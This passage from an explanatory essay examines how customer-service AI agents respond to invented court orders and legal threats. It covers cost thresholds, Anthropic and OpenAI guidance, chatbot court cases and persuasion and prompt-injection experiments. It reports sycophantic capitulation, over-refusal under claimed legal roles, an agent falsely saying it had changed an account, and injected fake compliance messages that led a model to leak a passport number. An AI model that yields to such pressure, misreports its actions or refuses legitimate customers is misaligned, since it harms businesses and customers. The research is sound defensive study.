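The number of false claims also depends partly on how the agent responds to them. If it pays whenever someone mentions a court, more people will mention one, as the spread of instructions for tricking Meta's support assistant suggests. An agent that checks such claims gives people less reason to invent them.

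These numbers are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own. They would also be very different for other legal claims. Faulty goods, for example, are far more common than court orders against shops. If 300 of the 10,000 customers correctly said the law entitled them to a remedy for a faulty product, and 200 said so falsely, 60% of the claims would be true. An agent that assumed every mention of the law was a trick would be wrong more often than right. The agent's decision should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as on these probabilities.

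### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Companies usually build agents on a model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and both have published guidance that bears on claims like the shopper's. Anthropic's is a constitution that describes the character and priorities it wants its model Claude to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to, and suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for the whole group. For the invented court order, this means considering all 205 customers, not only the one in the chat.

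The best response for the group of senders also depends on the possible harm. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, and to grant others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm. A $400 refund falls between these extremes.

Anthropic also wants Claude to follow a business's restrictions when they plausibly have a legitimate purpose, as a refund deadline easily does. But Claude should refuse to help a business act illegally against its own users, for example by violating consumer protection law. This protects customers from a shop that really is breaking the law, but it also gives a dishonest customer something to appeal to, because a false claim about consumer rights makes an ordinary refusal look like a violation. A more helpful rule here is that Claude should tell users what it can't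 help with, whatever the business's instructions, so that they can seek help elsewhere. An agent that follows this rule can decline the refund, and a customer with a genuine order will still know to take it elsewhere.

OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on ranking instructions. *Our approach to the model spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with a level of authority in what OpenAI calls the chain of command. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the letter and spirit of the higher one. The shop's refund policy is a developer instruction, so it outranks anything the shopper asks for.

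Damianakis and Psounis draw a rule from the Model Spec that applies directly to the first route: by default, a message can't override a higher-ranking instruction merely by sounding authoritative. They also summarize how several AI companies rank text. Customers' messages come below the developer's policy, and uploaded files have no authority to give instructions, so a PDF doesn't gain authority by looking like a court order.

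This ranking works well against a shopper who tries to give the agent orders, but an agent that follows it perfectly could still believe a false claim that makes the refund seem to qualify for one of the policy's exceptions.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He also noticed that OpenAI's description of the purpose of its highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on avoiding violations of applicable laws. That is a reasonable aim, but it could have the same side effect as Anthropic's protection for consumers. A model that puts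 more emphasis on obeying the law might give more weight to a customer's claim that refusing would break it, though only experiments could show whether this happens.

According to thezvi, the revised Model Spec also says models should seek clarification when they need it or offer safer alternatives. Clarification helps when an honest customer has been vague, but it does little against the shopper, who will confirm that the court order is real. A safer alternative is more promising, since the agent could offer to pass the claim to someone who can check it. This also seems closer to what the shop's owner would want. The owner may never have written a rule about court orders, but is unlikely to want $400 sent to an unknown card because a customer mentioned one.

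Neither document guarantees that a model will behave this way. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Model Spec.

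## Why refusing can look costlier than complying

A company may have reason to act on a claim that is probably false if wrongly ignoring it would be very expensive. In the invented figures above, the shopper's court order had about a 2.4% chance of being real. Whether the shop should pay the $400 depends on what it would cost to pay on a fake order and what it would cost to refuse a real one.

### The cost threshold

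Suppose for now that the agent can only pay or refuse. Let p be the chance that the claim is true, R the cost to the shop of refusing a true claim, and C the cost of granting a false one. R covers only what the refusal adds, such as penalties and legal fees, because the shop owes a genuine winner the $400 either way. Refusing a false claim or granting a true one adds no cost.

Averaged over many such chats, refusing costs p × R and complying costs (1 − p) × C. Complying is cheaper when

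p × R > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + R) > C, so complying is cheaper whenever

p > C/(C + R)

Suppose the shopper writes that the court will fine the shop $20,000 unless the money arrives today. If paying a false claim costs $400 (C) and refusing a true one costs $20,000 (R), paying is cheaper on average when the claim's chance of being true is above 400/20,400, or 1.96%. Here that chance is 2.4%. Refusing costs $488 on average and complying costs $390, so an agent that compared the two would pay, even though the claim is almost certainly false.

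The formula is sound, and fire crews use the same reasoning when they answer every alarm even though most are false. But the shop's result depends on an unchecked figure, a fixed number of liars and a choice of only two responses.

### Three ways the result reverses

The shopper supplied the $20,000 figure. With 40 false claims for every true one, complying looks cheaper once R exceeds 40 × $400, or $16,000. A liar can name any amount, so if the agent takes the stated loss at face value, a large enough threat will outweigh any doubt. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

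A company can estimate R from its own legal records instead. Suppose a refused customer with a genuine order writes to the legal department, and the delay costs the shop $200 in interest and fees. The threshold rises to 400/600, or 67%. A refusal in a chat is also easier to undo than a payment, since the shop can still pay tomorrow if the order is genuine, but it may never recover money sent to an unknown card.

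Paying also attracts more false claims. If the shop pays all 205 customers who mention a court order, it loses $80,000 to the 200 false claims. Refusing them all would cost $100,000 by the shopper's figure, because five of the claims are true. Paying stops being cheaper at 250 false claims, and at 2,000 it costs $800,000, while refusing still costs $100,000. An agent that considers one chat at a time will miss this, because no single refund causes the increase.

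The agent can usually escalate instead. If having someone check the claim costs $30, escalating costs less than either paying or refusing, using the shopper's own figures. It remains the cheapest choice for any p between 0.15% and 92.5%, provided that the person can verify the claim and the delay does no harm.

| Assumptions | Chance the claim is true | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of paying | Cost of escalating |
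|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's figure for R ($20,000) | 2.4% | $488 | $390 | $30 |
| Shop's own figure for R ($200) | 2.4% | $5 | $390 | $30 |
| Shopper's figure, 2,000 false claims | 0.25% | $50 | $399 | $30 |

In the middle row, refusing outright is cheaper for the shop than checking, but the five customers with real orders would then have to pursue their money themselves. The table does not include what that would cost them.

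### Whose costs these are

R and C measure the company's losses, so a company that looks only at them may refuse too many honest customers. Laws can correct this by making neglect expensive. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reports that California's governor signed such a law, covering access to a human, on September 28. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) explains that from January 1, 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or book a call back. Fines run up to $5,000 per violation. The law doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a court order, and the person who picks up may know no more about it than the agent did.

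The managers who run customer support may never see R or C. They watch how many chats the agent resolves, how often it transfers them and how satisfied customers are. Salesforce and Nubank both judged their agents partly on measures like these. A false refund looks good on all of them because the chat ends quickly and the customer leaves happy. The $400 loss turns up later in another department's accounts, if anyone notices it. If the agent refuses, the customer may come back angry, and if it escalates, it lowers the share of chats it resolves alone.

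Software vendors can have similar incentives. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges companies for conversations that a human finishes. Zendesk therefore earns more when its AI agent finishes a chat without human help.

Automating a chat saves far less than a wrong refund costs. A CFPB report on chatbots cites a 2017 forecast that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per customer interaction. At that rate, one wrong $400 refund would cancel the savings from about 570 chats, and one $30 escalation would cancel the savings from about 43. Modern agents do more than the chatbots of 2017 and probably save more per chat, but a company would still need many routine chats to make up for one wrong refund.

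Some companies have the opposite incentive. The CFPB also suggests that a business might choose automation to increase revenue, because automated systems may be less likely than people to waive fees or negotiate. Such a business would want its agent to refuse more often, including when the customer is right.

### Why a model might lean toward paying

A model has no job or money at stake, so its reasons for complying must differ from a frightened clerk's. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, borrows a distinction from psychology between normative influence, where people yield because they want someone's approval, and informational influence, where they treat what someone tells them as evidence. Wang argues that any influence on a language model must be informational because the model has nothing to gain or lose. The argument is less convincing about approval, because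 training can teach a model to act as if it wanted to please people even if it has nothing at stake.

The model may comply to spare the shop the $20,000 fine, because its instructions tell it to act for the shop. If this conjecture is right, telling the model that the shop's lawyers handle every court order, and that declining in the chat breaks no law, should remove most of the effect.

Training to satisfy users is a better-supported explanation. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and this rewards agreement with the user. Wang summarizes research that found the resulting tendency, called sycophancy, across many tasks, but its role in how models respond to legal claims is still conjecture. If sycophancy were the whole explanation, an equally insistent customer with no legal story should succeed just as often. Wang's own audit experiment gives some reason to doubt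 this, since most of the models resisted a client's finance chief who pushed for a more favorable figure.

The wording of the conversation may matter too. A typical policy sets a 30-day limit on refunds but doesn't give the cost of a wrong one, while the shopper's message names a court, a deadline and a $20,000 fine. A model that weighed only the losses in its context would count a large loss for refusing and none for paying. This is also conjecture, but a company could easily test it by adding a sentence about losses from false refunds to the policy and counting how often the agent still pays.

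More than one of these explanations may be true, and asking the model for its reasons may not show which ones are. Research that Wang cites found that step-by-step reasoning reduces sycophancy in a model's final decisions but can also hide it behind flawed justifications. An agent might therefore write that paying avoids a legal risk even though it would have paid any customer who kept insisting.

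The right remedy depends on why the model complies. Better information about legal procedure would help a model that misjudges the risk, but might do little for one that gives in to insistence. Training a model to resist pressure has its own drawback, because other work that Wang cites found that suppressing sycophancy can make models worse at changing their answers when they receive real evidence. A shop's agent trained this way might ignore a real note from the shop's own legal department.

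### What mistakes have cost companies

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction within a week, but Air Canada refused.

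Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

Refusing therefore added C$161.14, about a quarter, to what Air Canada would have paid by honoring the chatbot's answer. This real value of R is tiny beside the shopper's $20,000, but it leaves out staff time and bad publicity, which may have cost the airline more. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer quoted by National Magazine, asked whether Air Canada would have done better to settle, though he noted that it might have tried. The airline told the tribunal that it had given Moffatt a $200 coupon, but Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

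Moffatt won because they had reasonably relied on false information from the chatbot. A shopper who invents a court order could hardly show reasonable reliance, since they know the order doesn't exist. The ruling is more relevant to what the agent says while declining. If the agent wrongly tells an honest but confused customer that the law entitles them to a refund, and the customer spends money because of that, the shop may face a claim that a plain refusal would have avoided.

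DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the same approach in a judgment by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. According to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had given the clinic's two managing directors specialist titles they didn't hold. On May 12, 2026, the court ordered the clinic to stop making such statements. In June, the judgment was not yet final and the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

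This dispute began with a genuine legal demand. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that brought the case, asked the clinic to promise formally not to repeat the statements and to pay for the association's warning letter. The clinic admitted the mistake and corrected the chatbot, but didn't give the promise or pay. The association wrote again with a one-week deadline, and sued when it passed. Both letters went to the clinic itself, so its managers could take advice before they refused.

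China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January 2026, when it dismissed a user's claim for damages over a general AI app's answer. The app had invented a university campus, insisted that it existed and promised the user ¥100,000 if the answer proved wrong. According to Sixth Tone, the court found that the AI could not make a binding promise of its own and that the developer had not authorized it to make one on the company's behalf. The lawyer Ivy Liang adds that providers still need to warn users clearly that the output may be wrong. The ruling would be less reassuring for a shop, because a shop uses its agent to speak on its behalf about its own refunds.

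Companies also face threats over promises that customers have talked their chatbots into making. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* describes a case known only from an anonymous Reddit post by the owner of a small British business. A customer had persuaded the business's chatbot to offer 25% off, bargained it up to 80% and ordered goods worth more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel, the customer threatened to go to the small claims court and gave the owner three days to respond. Honoring the discount would have cost thousands of pounds in materials alone. According to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, the owner cancelled anyway and refunded the deposit. Hinojosa thinks businesses should generally be bound by what their chatbots promise, but accepts that this customer's conduct made the case easier.

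Publicity can put more pressure on a company than a court can. Hughes reported in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (2026) that a BMW dealer in Toronto withdrew a C$27,162.79 buy-back offer its chatbot had made by mistake, then honored it after journalists asked about it.

Some legal claims against companies involve large sums. In February 2024 a customer brought a proposed class action against Home Depot and Google over an AI tool that listened to support calls. The customer sought $5,000 for each violation of California's wiretapping law, with no cap on the total. Skadden, a law firm, noted a rise in threatened lawsuits under the same law. A company that ignored such a demand could lose far more than $20,000. But its lawyers would have to answer the demand, and an agent's refund tool could not settle it.

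Banks also face a risk when a chatbot misses a genuine claim. The CFPB warned that chatbots "may fail to recognize that a consumer is invoking their federal rights". Under US rules on electronic payments, a customer who reports an error in time starts a deadline for the bank to investigate, even if the customer doesn't name the law. The CFPB quotes a customer who was twice promised a dispute over chat and still couldn't find it in the bank's system. The bank's first duty is to record the complaint and investigate, so an agent can respect the customer's rights without deciding that the customer is correct.

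The warning has less force than it may appear to. CFPB said in its chatbot report that the report imposed no obligations. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including a data security circular that the chatbot report cites, but not the report itself. The bureau also announced that it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. Banks therefore have less reason to expect action from the bureau, but the notice changed no statute, and the bureau noted that state attorneys general can also bring cases.

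### Copyright takedown notices

Copyright law creates a much larger imbalance between the risks of refusing and complying. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a website that hosts other people's uploads can avoid liability for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, including promptly removing material after a proper notice. The host may ignore a notice but then risks losing that protection, and damages can reach $150,000 per work if a court finds willful infringement. If the host removes lawful material in good faith, the Act largely shields it from lawsuits by the uploader.

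For the host, R may be very large and C close to zero. If a wrongful removal costs the host $50 in lost business and a wrongful refusal costs $150,000, the threshold is about 0.03%. A host that considered only its own costs would remove nearly anything anyone complained about. The uploader bears most of the harm but can send a counter-notice, after which the host must generally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

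For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined about 1,800 copyright takedown requests, drawn from more than 108 million in a public archive, most of them sent to Google's web search. In about 4%, the material plainly didn't match the work the sender claimed to be protecting. Nearly 30% raised some question about their validity. These percentages count notices sent, whether or not the material was removed, and a badly written notice can still concern real infringement. But some hosts told the researchers in interviews that they removed material even when they doubted the claim, because they feared liability.

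A small 2004 experiment by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom measured wrongful removals directly. The group posted a text by Multatuli, a writer who died in 1887, on web pages at ten internet providers, then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven providers removed the text, although its copyright had expired long before. European law gave them a similar reason to remove first, since they could lose their legal protection once they knew of illegal material. Unlike an agent faced with a supposed court order, they could have discovered that the claim was false by looking up the author.

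The shop has a better reason to check than these providers did, because it pays for its wrong refunds. It could also learn from an earlier test by Oxford researchers, who posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, published in 1859, and complained that it infringed copyright. A British provider removed the text. An American provider asked for the statement under penalty of perjury that US law requires in a takedown notice, and the researchers went no further. A genuine copyright owner could have supplied that statement in a minute, but the researchers would have risked committing a crime by doing so.

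## Experiments on authority, citations and threats

An agent might grant a $400 refund over a false court order because it accepts the claim as true, because the threatened loss outweighs the refund, or because the customer keeps insisting. An experiment could separate these explanations by sending an agent the same forbidden refund request many times and changing only the story. Some requests would include no reason, some would include an irrelevant story of the same length, and others would include a threat to sue or a claim to have a court order.

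There appears to be no published experiment of this kind on a customer-service agent. The closest in setting is Zhang (2025), *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, which tested 100 attack messages on five models playing agents in ten kinds of business. Two of the five, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also scored every first reply, including their own. After adjustment for the kind of business and the scoring model, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.1 and 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. But Zhang grouped the attacks by technique, such as role play or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and no group isolates legal claims. The agents also had no tools, so an attack counted as successful if the reply complied with the attacker, although no payment could be made.

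Several other experiments hold a request fixed and vary one kind of pressure. None involves a court order, but they show when claims of authority affect a model.

### A famous scientist and a stranger

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help making regulated drugs. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a similar prompt that didn't, and ran 126,000 conversations in all.

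In the authority experiment, the model played a chemistry student who sees Marie Curie and an unknown woman standing nearby. The average compliance rate was 25% when the stranger asked the question and 35% when Curie asked it.

Across all seven principles, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The largest increase, from 47% to 83%, came from getting the model to answer a milder request first. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. The models reasoned before answering, and their reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was flattering them, but flattery still raised compliance overall.

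The ten-point effect of authority may not apply to other requests. Meincke and colleagues warn that the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording. They also chose drugs for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused, so even weak persuasion could change the result. Curie was a character in a story, and the user never claimed to be her, so the experiment measured the effect of a prestigious name rather than of a false claim about the user's identity. Curie also had expertise but, unlike a court, no power to give orders.

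*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), a preliminary study by the same group, found that persuasion raised the compliance of an older model, GPT-4o mini, from about 33% to 72%. Newer models may be harder to persuade, but the later study also used harder requests. The requests in the earlier study included asking the model to insult the user.

### Credentials and invented textbooks

A model that refused every drug request would pass Meincke and colleagues' test, but a customer-service agent can't refuse every customer who objects, because some are right. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models tell correct objections from incorrect ones. They gave each model questions in law, health, science and other subjects, and kept the questions it answered the same way four times. A simulated user then disputed each answer, pushing a wrong answer if the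 model was right and the right answer if it was wrong.

No user gave an argument. Each one simply disagreed, claimed a credential, repeated their demand, named a textbook without saying what was in it, or only asked the model to double-check. The textbook was invented when the user was wrong and real when the user was right. The table shows the share of correct answers each model abandoned.

| Model | Asked to double-check | Disagreement | Claimed credential | Invented textbook | Repetition |
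|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 1% | 3% | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 7% | 14% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 55% | 82% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 11% | 53% | 75% | 78% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4% | 56% | 66% | 81% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 21% | 74% | 62% | 74% | 79% |

Against the two GPT-6 models, claiming a credential worked little better than plain disagreement, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Citing an invented textbook had a clearer effect. Repetition looks most effective, but users who repeated themselves had up to five messages, while the others had at most three.

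A low rate in the table could mean that a model recognizes false corrections or that it rarely changes its mind. Basta and colleagues separated the two with a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments. Let H be the share of challenges a model accepts when the user is right, and F the share it accepts when the user is wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is

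d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. A model that gives in equally often to both kinds of user scores zero. Faced with a claimed credential, GPT-6 Luna accepted 61% of valid corrections and 7% of false ones, for a d′ of about 1.75. DeepSeek accepted 92% and 82%, for a d′ of about 0.48. DeepSeek corrected more of its errors, but mainly because it gave in to almost everyone.

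Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in than plain disagreement did, and made four worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. These comparisons are imperfect because each model's right and wrong answers came from different questions, and because a model might recognize a real textbook from its training.

More forceful claims did not generally work better. Four people rated how much pressure each statement applied, from "I work in this field" up to a claim to be a recognized authority on the subject. For GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, each extra point of rated pressure roughly halved the odds that the model would give in. Only Ministral 14B gave in reliably more often as the pressure rose. The stronger statements contained no extra evidence, so this result is a weak guide to how models respond when a liar adds a court's name and a case number.

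Basta and colleagues also tested a defense that instructed models to re-check an answer when a user merely insists or claims status, and to change it only if an argument or fact holds up. When users claimed credentials, the instruction cut GPT-6 Luna's false concessions from 7% to 1%, but it also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 61% to 32%. Llama got better at distinguishing valid corrections from false ones, though without the instruction it had given in to nearly everyone.

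The instruction would be risky in a shop. It tells the model to accept facts about the user's situation that only the user could know, which is sensible when a customer says that a lamp arrived broken. But a model could easily accept a claim about a court order on the same basis. Re-checking its answer, as it might for a mathematics problem, wouldn't help because the model can't work out whether a court has ruled.

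### Colleagues, clients and job offers

A listener may consider what a speaker stands to gain as well as what the speaker's credentials suggest they know. Wang tested this in the audit experiment, in which a model plays a senior associate checking a manufacturer's accounts. The model estimates a figure, such as an allowance for customers' unpaid debts. A follow-up message then tells it that someone considers the estimate too high or too low, and states explicitly that the objection comes with no new information. Wang tested twelve combinations of model and reasoning option, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, with 9,050 follow-up messages in total.

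An objection from the partner in charge of the audit significantly changed the average estimate in nine of the twelve settings. A colleague of equal rank and a reviewer from another firm each did so in seven. The manufacturer's finance chief had much less success in pushing for a figure closer to the company's own. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates for the finance chief, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials.

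The outside reviewer had no authority over the model's character, so rank can't explain that influence. Wang concludes that the models distinguish people with a stake in the result from people without one. That would count against the shopper, who wants the money. But the shopper reports the decision of a court, which has no stake in the refund, and nobody has tested whether the shopper's stake or the court's lack of one affects a model more.

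In a second part of the experiment, the objection came with a hint about the model's career. The partner mentioned a promotion, or the finance chief mentioned a job opening and praised the model's work. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, these hints made the models move less toward the figure the speaker wanted and raised their escalation rate by 41 percentage points. The models often called the hint a threat to their independence, particularly when it came from the client.

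Some of the resistance may have been a reaction to the praise. An earlier version of the partner's irrelevant remark implied approval of the model's work, and that alone made the models less willing to revise. Praise is less likely to explain the escalations, because the irrelevant remarks did not produce them. Auditors have well-known rules against job offers from clients, and the models evidently recognized the situation. A claimed court order may not make models as suspicious, since obeying a court is normally right.

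The models resisted documents much less than bare claims. In half of the trials, the model received three documents from the manufacturer's management, including a signed agreement, before anyone objected. In eleven of the twelve settings, the documents significantly moved the model's estimate toward management's figure, by 10% to 70% of the gap between that figure and the audit team's. Auditing standards call for this kind of evidence, and nothing in the experiment suggested forgery. But the same behavior would help a shopper who uploads a fake judgment, and a model's resistance to bare claims would not protect the shop from that.

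### The same pressure on an agent that can act

Basta and colleagues' other experiment is much closer to the shop's situation. Their customer-support agent can change the email address on an account, send a verification code to the address already on file, or escalate to a human. Its policy allows the change only if the system reports a valid code. A simulated customer presses for the change by claiming a credential, citing a source, saying that others agree or repeating the demand.

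Five of the seven models never changed an address without a valid code, in 960 conversations each. They included DeepSeek and Llama, which had abandoned most of their correct answers under pressure. All five also carried out at least 98% of the requests that did have a valid code, so they weren't refusing everyone.

The smallest model, Ministral 3B, broke the rule in 36% of the conversations where the customer claimed authority and in at most 5% under any other pressure. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule, but it refused half of the customers with valid codes. In a fifth of the conversations with valid codes, it told the customer it had changed the address when it had not.

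The rule was unusually easy to apply. A system message showed whether the code was valid, and the agent had instructions to treat that message as authoritative. The policy also specified what to do if the code was missing, and it had no exception for legal duties. The customer's claims gave the agent no reason to make an exception, since a specialist has no more right than anyone else to skip a security check. A court order, by contrast, would at least be a relevant reason to depart from a refund rule.

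The test that found no failures was also narrow, because all 960 conversations came from 30 scenarios built on the same template. The conversations were therefore not independent. Even if they had been, a true failure rate of up to about 0.3% could still have produced no failures.

### An invented legal limit

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test in which the model negotiates on the customer's side over matters such as refunds, bills and rent deposits. In one version of each negotiation, the other side invents a legal or policy limit on what it can offer. Liu compared this with a cooperative version in which the offers followed the same pattern, so only the language differed.

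Liu counted a breach when the model accepted terms worse than its client's limit, acted without a required approval or revealed private information. Across 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the invented limit did not change the breach rate. When the other side instead put instructions to the model in its message, the rate rose by 16 percentage points.

The result for the invented limit is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. A model that believed the limit could accept a poor offer that cost its client money but was still within the client's instructions, and Liu would not count that as a breach.

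The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate legal language from instructions. Liu quotes an injected message, posing as an automated compliance check, that says AI agents are required to confirm the account holder's passport number and home address. Gemma-4-12B supplied both. The message combines an invented compliance rule with an instruction, so we can't tell how much the mention of compliance contributed without testing the same demand in ordinary words. The comparison does suggest that a false legal statement is more dangerous when it includes exact instructions for the model.

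### Legal roles that cause refusals

Claiming authority can also make a model less helpful. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four small open-weight models harmless questions on subjects such as violence and crime. Some questions began by stating that the user was a defense lawyer or worked as counsel for a national supreme court. Three models refused significantly more often when the user claimed such a role, while the fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused, with or without the claim.

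Claiming a legal role also increased refusals with real court documents. When asked to extract key information from paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English versions when the user stated no role and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. For two of the models, a claimed legal role caused more refusals of the harmless questions than a prompt telling the model to ignore its restrictions.

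Kucherenko and colleagues suggest that the questions were already close to what the models had learned to refuse, and that adding the legal role made them refuse. Refunds are a much less sensitive subject, so the effect may not occur there. If it does, a company that measures only how often false legal claims succeed could miss it, because an agent that was more likely to refuse whenever a customer mentioned a court would do well on that measure while turning away customers with real court orders.

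### Why the results differ

Bare authority still affects some current models, but much more in some tasks than in others. A model's age explains only part of the variation between models. The GPT-6 models gave up far fewer correct answers than Llama 3.3, and in the audit experiment GPT-6 Astra never changed its estimate when a colleague or outside reviewer objected. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which are of similar age, responded differently when the audit partner objected. Sonnet revised its estimate in both directions, while Opus moved only toward the more cautious figure.

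DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable of the five models in Zhang's customer-service test, and it abandoned most of its correct answers under pressure in Basta and colleagues' question test. Yet it refused every unverified account change. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks and the attacks. An agent asked to change an address could follow a clear rule and read a trustworthy system message, while a model defending its answer to a difficult question had only its own reasoning to rely on.

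Basta and colleagues changed the task, the rule and the available evidence together, so they can't tell which of these protected the agents. Their results therefore don't show that actions are always safer than answers. If an agent has to decide whether a customer's story meets an exception in a refund policy, its action depends on its judgment of the story, and it may be as easy to influence as a model answering a question.

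The kind of claim also matters. Naming a textbook appears to offer evidence, even if the model can't open the book, and it worked better than claiming a credential against both GPT-6 models. The documents in the audit experiment contained actual information and had a large effect. A named law or case number would probably work more like a citation than a claim of expertise.

Wang summarizes other research that partly fits this pattern. An endorsement attributed to a verified source reversed most of a model's correct answers, while describing the user as an expert had almost no effect.

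Finally, the experiments gave the models different options. Meincke and colleagues' models could only answer, answer in part or refuse. The audit models could escalate, and the account agents could also send a new code. Being able to escalate should make it easier to resist pressure without ignoring the customer, which is consistent with the cost comparison for the $400 refund. But none of these experiments removed only this option, so its effect remains a plausible guess. Models also don't always use it. In Liu's results, when a company falsely claimed that its offer was final and that no appeal existed, the models asked for escalation in only 56% of negotiations.

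### How far the results apply to a court order

The evidence is most relevant to the case of a shopper who cites a law that doesn't exist. An invented statute is like an invented textbook in that the agent may be unable to consult either one. The table of abandoned answers gives good reason to expect that such a claim would influence some models. The table can't show how often the attack would succeed, because the account agents in Basta and colleagues' experiments resisted citations when they had a clear rule to follow.

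The account experiment is somewhat reassuring about claimed court orders if the policy requires a note from the legal department, because the agent could check for the note much as Basta and colleagues' agents checked for a valid code. It offers little reassurance if the policy only says "unless required by law".

The effect of threatening a lawsuit has the least evidence. None of these experiments told a model that refusing would lose its company money. The audit experiment hinted at benefits to the model's own career, not at threats. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* tests a threat on its own by warning a model playing a hospital worker that refusing an unsafe instruction will affect its evaluation. That consequence also falls on the worker rather than the employer, unlike a $20,000 fine.

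The hospital design would still adapt well to the shop. It includes a condition without pressure, and it runs every case both with and without an instruction to verify or escalate when a choice conflicts with policy or patient safety. A customer-service version could replace the warning with a threatened lawsuit or a court order, and test each under a strict refund policy and under one with a legal exception. It would also need customers with genuine orders that appear in the company's records, to measure how often the agent wrongly turns them away.

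## Tests with false stories and persistent customers

The experiments on single pressures mostly used short, fixed messages, but a dishonest customer can invent facts, wait for the agent to object and then change the story to answer the objection. Researchers test agents against such customers by having a second language model play the customer of an imaginary business.

### From honest customers to lying ones

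*τ-bench* has 115 tasks set in a shop and 50 set at an airline, according to *Lost in Simulation* (2026). The simulated customer has a private goal, such as returning a delivered order, and explains it over several messages. When the conversation ends, software checks whether the business's database matches the state that the correct actions would have produced, and whether the agent gave the customer any information the task required. The agent can choose its own words, but it fails the task if it sends a refund to the wrong card.

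Yao and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all of k attempts. In 2024, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing a shop task in all eight attempts was below 25%. The model is long out of date, but consistency still matters for security because a dishonest customer can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

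The customers in *τ-bench* don't plan deceptions, so Nakash and colleagues turned some of its tasks into τ-break, a security test with customers who do. They ran the 50 airline tasks with an agent that had no policy and did whatever customers asked, then compared its actions with the correct ones. After checking the differences by hand, they kept 20 tasks in which the extra actions broke a rule, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

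Most requests in the shop were legitimate, so Nakash and colleagues added a rule that the agent must verify a customer's secret token before acting. The tool for checking tokens always reported a failure, which turned 30 ordinary requests into forbidden ones. Because even honest customers could not pass verification, the shop test can't detect an agent that refuses too much.

### A planner that reads the policy

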